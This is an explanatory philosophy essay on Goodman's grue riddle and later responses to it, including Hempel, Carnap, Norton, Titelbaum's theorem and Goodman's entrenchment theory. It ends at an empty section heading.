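# Grue and the New Riddle of Induction: What a Learner Can Infer in Worlds with Odd Regularities

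## What Goodman's riddle asks

The new riddle of induction is a problem about which predictions past observations support. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) raised it in a 1946 paper and gave it its name and best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, every emerald examined so far has been green, so we infer that the next one will be green. Goodman invented a colour word, "grue", with which the same reasoning about the same emeralds leads to the prediction that the next one will be blue. Nobody accepts that prediction, but it is difficult to find a rule that separates it from the good one and also works in cases where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

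### Hume's problem, and why Goodman set it aside

The riddle builds on an older problem from Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which separated relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, from matters of fact. Thought alone can establish a theorem but not the colour of the next emerald, because a long run of green emeralds followed by a blue one involves no contradiction. Past experience cannot establish the colour either. Applying experience to new cases assumes that nature is uniform, and the support for that assumption is that nature has been uniform so far, which is another induction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents this circle as the standard sceptical challenge. Bertrand Russell thought that if nobody could meet it, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" (quoted in the Stanford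 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*). Hume's own account of prediction was psychological. He held that when one kind of event has often followed another, the mind forms a habit of expecting the sequence.

Many philosophers complained that Hume had explained why people make predictions but not what entitles them to do so. Goodman thought this complaint was confused (*The New Riddle of Induction*, 1955, ch. 3). He replied that if the critics want to know how anyone knows that a prediction will come true, nobody does. If they want a way to tell true predictions from false ones in advance, they are asking for foresight, which philosophy cannot supply.

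Goodman then turned to deduction, which people justify by showing that it follows the rules of logic. The rules need support too, and Goodman found it in the inferences that people already accept. Logicians drop a rule if it yields a conclusion they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. They make these adjustments until the rules and inferences agree, and Goodman held that this agreement is the only justification either can have. He acknowledged that the reasoning is circular but called the circle virtuous. John Rawls later named the procedure "reflective equilibrium". If it is good enough for deduction, it should be good enough for induction. The remaining task is to write down rules that fit accepted inductive practice, much as one might try to define "tree" to cover what people call trees.

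This may not settle Hume's problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Karl Popper took up Russell's example of a person whose mental habits do not follow the usual inductive rules. If the rules are based only on how minds work, we can say that this person differs from other people, but not that they reason badly. Goodman's appeal to accepted practice raises a similar worry, since a community could bring its bad habits and its rules into agreement. But anyone who tries to write the rules down still faces the new riddle, whatever they believe the rules are based on.

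### Instances, laws and accidents

When Goodman took up the question, the most careful attempt to write down rules of confirmation was by Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Hempel (1945) took the evidence and the hypothesis as given and asked when the evidence confirms the hypothesis. He hoped to find criteria as objective as the logical rules for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. He was not looking for a way to discover hypotheses, and argued that no mechanical rule could lead from laboratory observations to the concept of an electron.

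A generalisation seems to gain support from its instances, as when a black raven supports "All ravens are black", but this idea is hard to make exact. Suppose that evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it, and also confirms whatever that hypothesis entails. Take two unrelated statements, A and B. "A and B" entails A, so A confirms "A and B". "A and B" also entails B, so A confirms B. Every statement would then confirm every other. Goodman traced the fault to the treatment of conjunctions. Establishing A settles part of "A and B" but gives no support to B, whereas real confirmation makes further cases more credible. Hempel's repair was to count evidence as an instance only if it attributes to particular things what the hypothesis attributes to everything. For example, the fact that a particular piece of copper conducts electricity is an instance of "All copper conducts electricity".

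Hempel's criterion depends only on the form of the sentences, but Goodman gave two hypotheses of the same form that differ in whether their instances support them. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, whereas finding that one man in this room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men in the room are. Goodman called the copper generalisation lawlike and the one about the room accidental. A generalisation is lawlike if its instances can support it, even if it is false or unimportant to science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* adds a second difference. If all copper conducts electricity, then the thing in my hand would conduct if it were copper, but even if every man in the room is a third son, it does not follow that another man would be one if he walked in.

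Goodman granted that people use background knowledge to judge these cases. They know that samples of one material usually agree in conductivity, and that men at a lecture usually differ in how many older brothers they have. But under Hempel's definition this knowledge makes no difference. However many reports about other audiences are added to the evidence, the third son in this room still supports the generalisation about this room exactly as much as before.

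### From marbles to emeralds

Goodman (1946), *A Query on Confirmation*, had already given a reason to doubt that patching the definition to handle third sons would be enough. Someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, up to and including VE Day, the day in May 1945 that marked the end of the war in Europe. All ninety-nine are red, and one expects the hundredth to be red. Now let "S" be true of a marble if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S. If instances confirm, they confirm that the hundredth is S too, which means it is not red, because it is drawn after VE Day. The example doesn't depend on dates. "S" could instead mean "red and not marble number 100, or not red and marble number 100".

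The paper also contains an example of Hempel's in which the peculiar description is the one to trust. A machine tosses up a ball every minute, and in ninety-six tosses every third ball, and no other, is red. The theory of confirmation that Hempel had developed with Paul Oppenheim gives different degrees of support to the prediction that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red, red, depending on how the tosses are described. If one records them singly, a third are red, and the degree is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.15. If one records them in threes, all thirty-two groups fit the description "non-red, non-red, red", and the degree is 1. The single-toss record leaves out the order of the colours, but Goodman argued that a fuller record that includes it can do worse. Even if the ninety-six colours had come in no order at all, one could define a predicate for that exact sequence, and the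 theory would give a degree of 1 to its exact repetition.

The emeralds of 1955 put the point in its standard form. Choose a date *t*, the switch date.

- A thing is **grue** if it is examined before *t* and green, or not so examined and blue.
- A thing is **bleen** if it is examined before *t* and blue, or not so examined and green.

The table shows what colour a thing must have for each word to apply to it.

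| Word | Thing examined before *t* | Thing not so examined |
|---|---|---|
| green | green | green |
| blue | blue | blue |
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |

Suppose that *t* is about to arrive and that a thousand emeralds have turned out green. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Each of the thousand is green, so each is an instance of "All emeralds are green".
2. Each of them is green and was examined before *t*, so each is grue, and each is an instance of "All emeralds are grue".
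3. If instances confirm generalisations by virtue of form alone, the thousand emeralds confirm both generalisations, and to the same degree.
4. Take an emerald that nobody examines until after *t*. From "All emeralds are green" it follows that this emerald is green.
5. From "All emeralds are grue" it follows that this emerald is grue. It was not examined before *t*, so it is blue.

The two predictions cannot both be true, and by Hempel's definition the evidence favours neither. With a suitable predicate, the same evidence would equally support predicting any other colour. Goodman constructed a subject term in the same way: "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far have been grue, so by Hempel's definition the emeralds confirm that roses examined after *t* will be blue. The definition therefore excludes almost none of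 the bad inductions it was meant to rule out.

Goodman thought the riddle mattered even though nobody uses "grue". He granted that people manage perfectly well without a theory of induction, but argued that anyone who wants one cannot excuse its absurd results by promising never to run into them. He also thought that grue exposed what was missing in Hume, which was that habits do not form around every regularity. "Regularities are where you find them," he wrote, "and you can find them anywhere." For example, at any point before the final sentence of Goodman's lecture, every word so far had come before that sentence, but no listener concluded that every word still to come would do so too.

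Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that either the argument for green emeralds is bad, like the argument for grue ones, or the two arguments differ in some relevant way. Neth, in *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words of One Syllable*, distinguishes three views. The first is that people may merely be used to green, and have nothing to say to strangers who are used to grue. Goodman's own solution, which looks to how often people have projected a predicate in the past, is close to this view. The second is that green things may really be alike in a way that grue things are not, in which case someone has to explain what that likeness is. The third is that the grounds for preferring green may lie elsewhere. Neth adds that the strangers must not be able to use these same grounds to defend grue, a condition that is useful for testing any solution. It is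 hard to meet because people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" from those words and a date, just as English speakers define "grue".

### Two readings of "grue"

On Goodman's definition, no emerald changes colour. If all emeralds are grue, those that people examined before *t* have always been green and the rest have always been blue. Many writers use the word differently, for a thing that is green until *t* and blue from then on. If all emeralds are grue in that sense, every emerald turns blue at *t*, including those already examined. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, traces this colour-change reading to a 1960 paper by Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein, and points out that Goodman adopted it without protest when replying to them.

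Kowalenko was answering Rami Israel, who had argued in 2004 that the colour-change reading weakens the riddle. A critic can dismiss the hypothesis on that reading because things do not all change colour at one moment without a cause. Goodman's reading requires only an unlucky order of discovery, as when someone happens to take all the green marbles out of a jar before reaching the blue ones. Kowalenko replies that even on the colour-change reading, a person brought up on "grue" would see no change at *t*, since to them the emerald was grue and stays grue. This seems right as far as it goes. Both readings yield a riddle, and Goodman later remarked that it is basically the same one.

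Answers to the riddle often work for only one of the two readings of "grue". Warren (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Grue*, discusses a popular answer that says an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. That is true on Goodman's definition. It is false on the colour-change reading, because before *t* a green emerald is grue whether or not anyone looks at it. Arguments from random sampling also need Goodman's definition, since they concern the probability that a fair draw would pick out all the green emeralds first. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, warns against solutions that work only if things change colour. One such solution appeals to the lack of a cause for the change. Writers on simplicity tend to assume colour change too. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers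 emeralds that are green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, uses "green till y2020 and blue thereafter". The choice of reading matters less for their work, which concerns the length of a written hypothesis, because in English either kind of grue adds a date and a second colour.

### Gruesome worlds and what a learner starts with

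The grue hypothesis, treated so far as something to rule out, could also be true. We can call a world gruesome if a generalisation of this kind holds in it, or if objects there change their perceptible properties at moments that nothing observed earlier reveals. Some gruesome worlds give their inhabitants more evidence than others. *green emeralds grue diamonds*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a planet called Chiron Beta Prime where people regularly see objects change colour and can investigate how it happens. They have evidence about change that people on Earth lack, so it may be reasonable for them to project predicates that would be foolish to project here. An inhabitant of a world whose emeralds all turn blue once, without warning, has no such evidence, because up to *t* that person's observations match those of someone in a world where emeralds stay green.

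Probability theory shows where such a learner's expectations come from. A **prior** is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to the hypotheses before seeing the evidence. A **likelihood** is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that all emeralds are green and that all are grue, and starts with probabilities of 9/10 and 1/10, or odds of nine to one for green. To update, the learner multiplies the odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. Under both hypotheses, an emerald examined before *t* is certain to be green, so both likelihoods are 1 and the odds stay at nine to one, even after a thousand such emeralds. A learner who started with the odds reversed would still favour grue by nine to one. A learner's **inductive bias** is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another that fits the data equally well,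 and in this example it comes from the prior.

A learner cannot escape the riddle by having no bias. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) considers a prior that treats every possible sequence of green and blue emeralds as equally probable. Suppose there are a hundred emeralds and the first ninety-nine are green. Two sequences remain, one ending in green and one in blue. Because they were equally probable at the start, the learner still gives the last emerald a one-half chance of being green, the same as before seeing any emeralds.

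Likelihoods separate green from grue once *t* has passed, because a green emerald first examined after that date has probability 1 if all emeralds are green and 0 if all are grue. Chart set the switch date at 1 January 2000, and Hutter set it at 2020. Emeralds stayed green after both dates, which refuted those two grue hypotheses but none whose switch date is still in the future.

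## Why form, time and language do not separate green from grue

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, turned this objection into a rule that inductions may use only **purely qualitative** predicates, not **positional** ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction, a predicate is positional if its definition refers to a particular time or place, and purely qualitative if it has no such definition, for instance because it is one of the basic words of the language. The rule excludes the examples so far, since "man in this room" refers to a place, Goodman's "S" refers to VE Day, and "grue" refers to *t*.

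### Goodman's reply to Carnap

Goodman answered that "green" is positional too, for anyone whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen". Such a person would define our words like this:

- A thing is **green** if it is examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen.
- A thing is **blue** if it is examined before *t* and bleen, or not so examined and grue.

These definitions are correct. A green emerald examined before *t* is grue, so it meets the first half of the definition of "green". A green emerald not examined before *t* is bleen, so it meets the second half. A blue thing meets neither half, because it is bleen if examined before *t* and grue otherwise.

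Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, points out that exchanging "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns the English speaker's definitions into the grue speaker's, word for word. So any formal defect that an English speaker finds in "grue", such as a mention of *t* or an "or", is one that a grue speaker finds in "green". The length of the definitions does not separate the two either, since it depends on the language in which they are written. The same exchange threatens the idea that an observed emerald would still have been green, but not grue, if nobody had observed it, because a grue speaker can assert that it would still have been grue, but not green. *Counterfactuals and Grue* argues that this threat fails.

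Carnap's restriction would also be too strict for plain English. *Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum, 2010) gives the example of "at home", which applied to Titelbaum at one address in his first year of graduate school, at another for the next few years and at a third near the end. One could still safely predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. Aristotelian physics held for centuries that lifeless objects naturally moved in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it. That theory was false, but mentioning a place was not enough reason to dismiss it.

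### Dates, eyes and instruments

Goodman's reply concerns definitions, but a critic may look instead at how people apply the words. In 1968 the philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out one difference. Someone who wakes in a room with no calendar can see whether an emerald is green, but must find out the date to tell whether it is grue. *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019) defends a related asymmetry, in which our evidence that the emeralds are grue depends on our evidence that they were examined before *t*. Christopher Dorst had objected that this asymmetry also varies with the speaker's language. The 2019 paper replies that his argument is inconclusive at best and that he misconstrues the kind of dependence at issue.

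An ordinary person who has learnt the word "grue" needs to know the date to apply it. To keep the symmetry between "green" and "grue", Goodman's defender has to imagine someone who sees grue directly. Gemes (1987) describes such a person in *The World in Itself*, using the colour-change reading of "grue". From the switch date on, blue things give this person the visual impressions that green things gave before. A teacher could teach this person "grue", but not "green", by pointing to samples before and after the date. One may object that the person's eyes have changed. Gemes replies that this objection assumes our vocabulary for physiology, and that in grue-like terms the person's eyes have stayed the same and ours have changed.

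It is harder to imagine such a person on Goodman's own definition. After *t*, a green emerald from an old collection is still grue because someone examined it before *t*, while a green emerald fresh from the mine is bleen. The two stones reflect the same light. A change in the eyes at *t* would make both look bleen, so a person who sorted them correctly by sight would have to see whether anyone had examined each stone before *t*. Swinburne's test therefore does distinguish green from grue for any creature whose eyes respond only to the light that reaches them.

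It is less clear that this difference gives us a reason to project "green". Gemes notes that physicists project "negatively charged", though nobody can learn that predicate by being shown examples. In Titelbaum's opposite case, people can tell at once that a substance is odourless, but the chemicals humans can smell have almost nothing in common scientifically. How easily we apply a word depends partly on our bodies, and we need a further argument to show that this ease is relevant to emeralds.

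Measuring instruments seem more promising. A spectrometer, which measures the frequencies in light, gives the same reading for green emeralds before and after *t* but different readings for grue ones. Norton gives a similar example with shapes. Emeralds are carved as left or right hands, and an emerald is "reft-handed" if it is either examined before *t* and right-handed, or not examined before *t* and left-handed. A glove that fits the reft-handed emeralds examined before *t* will not fit the other reft-handed ones.

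Gemes answers this too. Suppose every green thing has microstructure X and every blue thing has microstructure Y. Then let a thing have microstructure greX if it has X before the switch date or Y from then on. Something that stays grue, in the colour-change sense, keeps greX, and something that stays green loses it. A grue speaker can redescribe spectrometer readings and gloves in the same way. But each move preserves the symmetry only by redefining something more, so one may ask what would happen if a grue speaker redefined everything.

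### Redescribing the whole of science

Norton argues that the riddle loses its novelty whether or not the grue speaker gets that far. He draws an analogy with physics, where adding the same constant to the gravitational potential at every point in space changes the numbers but not the motions of planets and falling stones, because only differences in potential affect motion. Physicists treat the two sets of numbers as two descriptions of one field. Norton thinks we should usually take the same view when two descriptions of the whole of science match sentence for sentence. This does not prove that they describe the same facts. Someone could still insist on a hidden difference, but nobody could express it in either description.

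Norton could not find a simple way to exchange green and blue throughout physics, so he illustrates the point with a different hypothetical change, in which all lengths and durations double and all masses halve at *t*.

- The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so its value stays the same.
- Planck's constant, which links the energy of light to its frequency, has the units of mass times length squared divided by time. The factors are 1/2, 4 and 1/2, so its value stays the same too.
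- Light that had a frequency of 550 terahertz, which is green, now has a frequency of 275 terahertz, which is infrared.

In this description emeralds are green before *t* and infrared afterwards. No experiment would reveal the change, because every clock, prism and colour sample changes in step. (Norton has to leave out gravity, since the gravitational constant would quadruple.) Norton concludes that only the units have changed. "All emeralds stay green" and "All emeralds turn infrared at *t*" then conflict no more than "This is 1 long" and "This is 2.54 long" do when one speaker uses inches and the other centimetres. Past emeralds support both claims about emeralds equally, as they should.

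If the redescription is only partial, some fact still distinguishes green from grue, and a theory of induction can use it. Norton's example is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but do not generally share grue-like properties. In his view, Goodman therefore refuted only theories that cannot use facts like this, such as the bare rule that instances confirm generalisations.

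The argument about complete redescription seems sound, but it does not address the rival who made the riddle troubling. Someone who has translated all of science into grue terms expects to see after *t* exactly what we expect to see, whereas Goodman's rival expects emeralds that our spectrometers would register as blue. This rival has not redescribed everything, so Norton has to rely on the fact about gems. But that fact extends beyond *t*, and among the gems examined so far, types that have agreed in colour have also agreed in the grue-like counterpart of colour. Norton grants that we must ask how we know the fact about gems, and that the answer lies in further inductions in gemology and chemistry. He classes this as the old problem of choosing between continuations of a pattern. Even so, each of those inductions has its own gruesome rival, and a learner needs some basis for preferring one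 to the other.

### Why "nature is uniform" does not help

Gemes argues that the general premise Hume discussed, that nature is uniform, has no definite content until someone chooses the predicates. If so, adding this premise does not end the chain.

He begins with the rule "Assume the future will be like the past". Applied to both "green" and "grue", it gives contradictory predictions about emeralds after the switch date. Weakening the rule to say that the future will resemble the past in most respects does not solve the problem. For any predicate P for which we expect things to go on as before, we can define a second predicate that is true of a thing if it is P before the switch date, or not P from then on. If things go on as before with regard to P, they change with regard to the second predicate. The future will therefore differ from the past in at least as many respects as it resembles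 it, so it cannot resemble the past in most respects.

A defender of the premise that nature is uniform can say that only real properties count. This gives the premise a meaning, but the defender must then explain why "green" names a real property and "grue" does not. Gemes goes further. He compares change of colour with motion, which physicists describe only relative to a frame of reference, and holds that "the universe in itself is neither uniform nor non-uniform". The counting argument alone does not establish this, because it leaves open that some predicates are special in a way that has yet to be explained. It does establish that someone who learns only that nature is uniform has learnt nothing about the next emerald, since a grue speaker in a world where all emeralds are grue would also call them perfectly uniform.

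### Titelbaum's theorem

Goodman concluded that no syntactical test, meaning one based only on the arrangement of symbols, can pick out the projectible hypotheses, but his examples supported only a weaker claim. Titelbaum observes that Goodman discussed only a handful of theories, all by his contemporaries, and made a mistake in his case against Hempel. Goodman claimed that Hempel's definition lets anything confirm anything, but Hempel had proved that under it the same evidence never confirms contradictory hypotheses. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes*, also argues that grue is no more of a problem for Hempel's theory than Hempel's own paradox of the ravens, in which a white shoe confirms "All ravens are black". Titelbaum's theorem does not depend on this dispute because it covers every syntactical theory.

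The theorem is about the relation in which evidence E favours hypothesis H over hypothesis K. Titelbaum supposes that this relation is objective, so it depends on E, H and K and not on who is reasoning or in what language. He then considers three conditions.

- **Antisymmetry.** If E favours H over K, then E does not favour K over H.
- **Substantivity.** In at least one case, E favours H over K although the three are logically independent, which means that every combination of truth and falsity among them is possible.
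- **Identical treatment of predicate permutations.** Suppose that in some adequate language, exchanging predicates turns H into K and K into H and leaves E saying the same thing. Then E favours neither hypothesis.

An adequate language is rich enough to show the structure that matters. A language that used a single letter for each of the sentences "The first thousand emeralds were green" and "The next emerald will be green" would hide what they share. A formal theory would be expected to meet the third condition, since it depends only on the pattern of symbols, and the green and grue hypotheses have the same pattern.

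Titelbaum proves that no relation meets all three conditions. He shows how to build, for any independent E, H and K, an adequate language in which exchanging predicates swaps the hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. In one of his examples, we draw a ball from a well-shaken urn of balls numbered 1 to 10 and learn that its number is from 1 to 5. This seems to favour "The number is odd" over "The number is from 4 to 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are from 4 to 7.

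To apply the construction, we sort the ten numbers by which of the three statements they make true. The numbers 1 and 3 fit the evidence and the first hypothesis but not the second. Only 4 fits the evidence and the second hypothesis but not the first. The construction needs these two groups to be the same size, so we split 4 into two cases using an unrelated property, such as whether the ball's mass in grams has a 3 in its first decimal place. Outside the evidence, 9 fits only the first hypothesis and 6 only the second, so those groups are already equal. We now introduce two new predicates, F and G, as follows.

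| Outcome | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with the extra property, 4 without it, 6 | true | false |
| 1, 3, 9 | false | true |
| 2, 5, 7 | true | true |
| 8, 10 | combinations left over | combinations left over |

Each outcome in the top row has a partner below it in the second row. The first kind of 4 is paired with 1, the other kind with 3, and 6 with 9. Further predicates distinguish the outcomes within a row, and partners agree on them. If we exchange F and G, partners change places and 2, 5 and 7 stay put. This turns the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 into 4, 5, 6 and 7, and vice versa, but leaves the evidence, 1 to 5, unchanged. A formal theory in this language must therefore treat the two hypotheses alike. The original reason for favouring "odd" no longer applies, because in the new language the evidence leaves six cases instead of five, and each hypothesis covers three of them.

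Most people will feel that the new language is perverse and that 4 should count as one case. But a formal theory can't support this judgment, because it deals only with symbols and not with what they mean. We could restrict the theory to certain approved languages, but then our choice of languages would settle the question that the theory was supposed to settle.

The theorem also applies to methods that nobody has formalised, because its three conditions do not mention formal theories. Titelbaum treats the method of judgement as a black box that takes evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict. If the verdicts ever go beyond logic, the method favoured some properties over others before any evidence arrived. Titelbaum pictures evidence as a circle on a map of possible worlds. The evidence rules out the worlds outside the circle but does not rank those inside. Goodman (1984) similarly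 wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between sentences.

Titelbaum notes that the theorem extends to background propositions stated in the same language, so even if we added Norton's fact about gems to the evidence, we would still need a prior preference. The theorem also bears on Goodman's hope of justifying induction by adjusting rules and accepted inferences to fit each other. Suppose two people apply this procedure to the same evidence, one starting with "green" on the list of preferred properties and the other with "grue". If their verdicts differ, the result depends on where they began. If their verdicts always agree, Titelbaum proves that the procedure itself favours some properties.

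### What the theorem leaves open

Titelbaum proves the theorem for simple languages, which can say that particular things have particular properties and can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not". They contain no general words such as "all" and no statements about properties themselves, such as that two colours are similar. He regards this restriction as the best objection to the result, since someone could hold that evidence begins to favour hypotheses only when it is complex enough to include such statements. He notes that, on this view, a creature with only simple evidence could never make a reasonable prediction. Norton's discussion suggests that adding similarity would not help much, because a grue speaker can define a counterpart of "same colour" under which all grue things match, but this does not prove the theorem for richer languages. Titelbaum's proof also does not cover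 pairs of hypotheses that exhaust the possibilities, such as a hypothesis and its denial.

There may well be natural properties, which mark real likenesses between things, and green may be one of them. The theorem does not rule this out. But Titelbaum denies that anyone could work out which properties are natural from evidence alone, because they would first need to know what the evidence favours, and that requires already knowing which properties are natural.

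Titelbaum cannot rule out the alternative that people know the list by reason, before any experience, but he finds it hard to believe, partly because judgements of this sort have changed so much. It once seemed reasonable, for example, to sort objects by whether they lay above or below the Moon. He also objects to the view that favouring depends on the true list even though nobody can tell what it contains. He argues that the followers of Copernicus could tell that the evidence had come to favour their theory, although they were wrong about many of the basic categories of astronomy.

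Titelbaum prefers to give up the assumption that favouring depends only on the evidence and the hypotheses. It would also depend on something the reasoner brings, perhaps a native language, a scientific tradition or a prior, so people would use evidence to reason from where they already stand. He acknowledges the drawback that two people could have the same evidence about emeralds, expect different colours after *t*, and both be rational.

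## Entrenchment and natural kinds as grounds for choosing predicates

If neither logic nor the evidence determines which predicates to project, a learner must already prefer some of them. Goodman traced this preference to the record of past predictions. A predicate is **entrenched** to the extent that people have projected it, or any other predicate true of the same things. People had projected "green" for thousands of years before Goodman made up "grue". In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he gives a procedure for sorting hypotheses by how entrenched their predicates are.

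### Goodman's procedure

The procedure applies to hypotheses of the form "All A are B". It begins with three checks against the evidence.

- A hypothesis is **supported** if somebody has found an A that is B.
- It is **violated** if somebody has found an A that is not B.
- It is **exhausted** if no A remains unexamined, so that there is nothing left to predict.

Gruesome hypotheses can pass these checks as easily as familiar ones, so the next step is to compare entrenchment. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) considers two hypotheses that are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted but make incompatible predictions. One **overrides** the other if it has a much better entrenched predicate in one position, A or B, and a predicate at least as well entrenched in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies hypotheses on this basis.

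- **Projectible:** the hypothesis passes all three checks, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.
- **Unprojectible:** the hypothesis is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- **Nonprojectible:** the hypothesis passes the checks and nothing overrides it, but the same is true of some hypothesis that conflicts with it.

Suppose again that *t* is about to arrive and that a thousand emeralds have turned out green.

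1. "All emeralds are green" is supported and unviolated, and some emeralds remain unexamined.
2. The same is true of "All emeralds are grue", because each of the thousand is also grue.
3. The two hypotheses conflict over any emerald that nobody examines before *t*.
4. Both have "emerald" in the first position. In the second, "green" has a long record and "grue" has almost none, so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.
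5. "All emeralds are grue" is therefore unprojectible. "All emeralds are green" is projectible if it also overrides its other rivals, such as the hypothesis that later emeralds will be red.

Once someone digs up a new emerald after *t*, its colour will contradict one of the two hypotheses, so entrenchment will no longer matter in choosing between them.

The first position matters for "emerose", Goodman's word for emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later. Suppose every rose so far has been red. "All emeroses are green" fits the evidence and implies that roses examined after *t* are green. The conflicting hypothesis "All roses are red" overrides "All emeroses are green" because "red" is about as well entrenched as "green", and "rose" is far better entrenched than "emerose".

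Sometimes the procedure gives no answer. Suppose every owl that naturalists have seen is brown and every bird they have seen on volcanic islands is black, but nobody has yet seen an owl on such an island. "All owls are brown" and "All birds on volcanic islands are black" make conflicting predictions about the first owl found there. If the predicates are about equally entrenched, both hypotheses are nonprojectible and the naturalists should wait and see, which seems right.

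### New words and new sciences

A rule that rewards long use seems to work against new scientific terms, which start with no record. But entrenchment only breaks ties, so a hypothesis with a new term can be projectible as long as no better entrenched rival fits the evidence. Goodman also held that the class of things a word applies to becomes entrenched, rather than the word itself. "Element with atomic number 79" therefore took over the whole record of "gold" when chemists began to use it.

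A word for a new class can inherit entrenchment. Goodman called one predicate a parent of another if it is true of the class that the other picks out. When Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium in 1875, nobody had projected "gallium". But chemists had often projected "chemical element", for example in concluding that each element has its own melting point. Because gallium is a chemical element, "gallium" inherits entrenchment from "chemical element". A word for gallium examined before *t* and zinc examined later does not, because that mixture is not an element. Goodman compared inherited entrenchment only when the predicates' entrenchment from their own past use was about equal. Inherited entrenchment is closely tied to what he called overhypotheses, generalisations about which kinds of generalisation hold.

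This meets most of the objection but not all of it. If a physicist has measured only slow-moving bodies, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy fit the results equally well, within the accuracy of the instruments. Newton's is much better entrenched, so it overrides Einstein's, and the physicist will predict the wrong energies for fast particles. Goodman could reply that he was describing valid induction, which can lead to false conclusions. But the example shows that choosing predicates by entrenchment favors the old ones just when a science is about to change them.

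Critics have also attacked the definitions themselves. The 1965 article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argued that the theory does not solve the riddle. Dorst's thesis mentions a later series of attacks by Andrzej Zabludowski, which Goodman and Joseph Ullian answered one by one.

### What a history of use can justify

The most common complaint about the theory is that it describes a habit without showing that the habit is reliable. Dorst replies on Goodman's behalf that the riddle contains two tasks, stating which inductions people accept and explaining why those inductions deserve acceptance. Goodman was trying to do the first, while most philosophers want the second. In a 1947 letter to W. V. Quine and Morton White, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that he could not define projectibility but could usually tell whether a predicate had it. He wanted a rule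 that would match these judgements and thought that induction, like deduction, could have no further justification.

Goodman thought that entrenched predicates were the right ones because they were entrenched, not by luck: "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones." This is fair if "right" means only that a community accepts inductions that use them, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that emeralds will be green after *t*.

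A community that had always projected "grue" and "bleen" would have predicted successfully exactly as often as we have, because the two vocabularies agree about everything examined before *t*. By Goodman's rule, "grue" would be projectible for this community, and its members would be as justified in expecting a blue emerald as we are in expecting a green one. Entrenchment therefore fails Neth's test, because the community can defend "grue" on the same grounds we use to defend "green". Goodman would probably have accepted this result. In later work he held that there is no single world apart from the versions of it that people construct, and the Stanford entry treats the dependence of projectibility on language as part of that view. The result is harder to accept for someone who knows of both communities and has to bet on the color of the next emerald.

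Dorst also applies the entrenchment theory to itself. Let a hypothesis be "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the date is before *t*, or unprojectible and the date is later. Up to *t*, the evidence that entrenched hypotheses are projectible is equally good evidence that they are protoprojectible. Choosing "projectible" because it is the better entrenched word assumes that entrenchment will still be the right guide after *t*.

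Goodman argued that other rules for choosing predicates turn out to be appeals to entrenchment. In 1960 Barker and Achinstein proposed that a painter can represent green at all times with one pigment but needs two for grue. Goodman replied that a painter could represent grue in a single picture with black and white cross-hatching. If the critics allow only the usual ways of representing colours, they are relying on custom and might as well do so openly. Dorst shows that one could extend this reply even to a written list of all the projectible predicates. The list would work only for readers who gave the words their usual meanings, so Goodman could call it an indirect appeal to entrenchment. That extension seems to go too far, because "Emeralds contain beryllium" also depends on the usual meanings of its words, yet it is a statement about emeralds and not about custom.

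Dorst's main objection is that a learner could not find out what is entrenched. To count past projections of the class of green things, the learner must know that people meant that class when they said "green". But everything people have examined and called green so far was also grue. Pointing to samples does not help, since each sample belongs to both classes, and an explanation uses other words that raise the same doubt. Looking only at their own past usage does not help the learner either. Dorst compares the problem to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If a person has only added numbers below 57, every answer they have given fits "quus" as well as "plus", and it is hard to say what makes it true that they meant "plus".

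Goodman might answer that every explanation has to take something as clear, and that what people mean by "green" is clear enough. Dorst replies that the same argument casts doubt both on which classes matter in nature and on which classes people's words pick out, so treating only the second question as settled is arbitrary. This objection succeeds against Goodman because he denied that people are born with a tendency to pick out green rather than grue, and called our categories "chance choices sanctified by habit". Anyone who accepts an inborn tendency can explain why some predicates became entrenched, but then the tendency explains the choice of predicates, and their history of use adds little to the explanation.

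### An evolved sense of similarity

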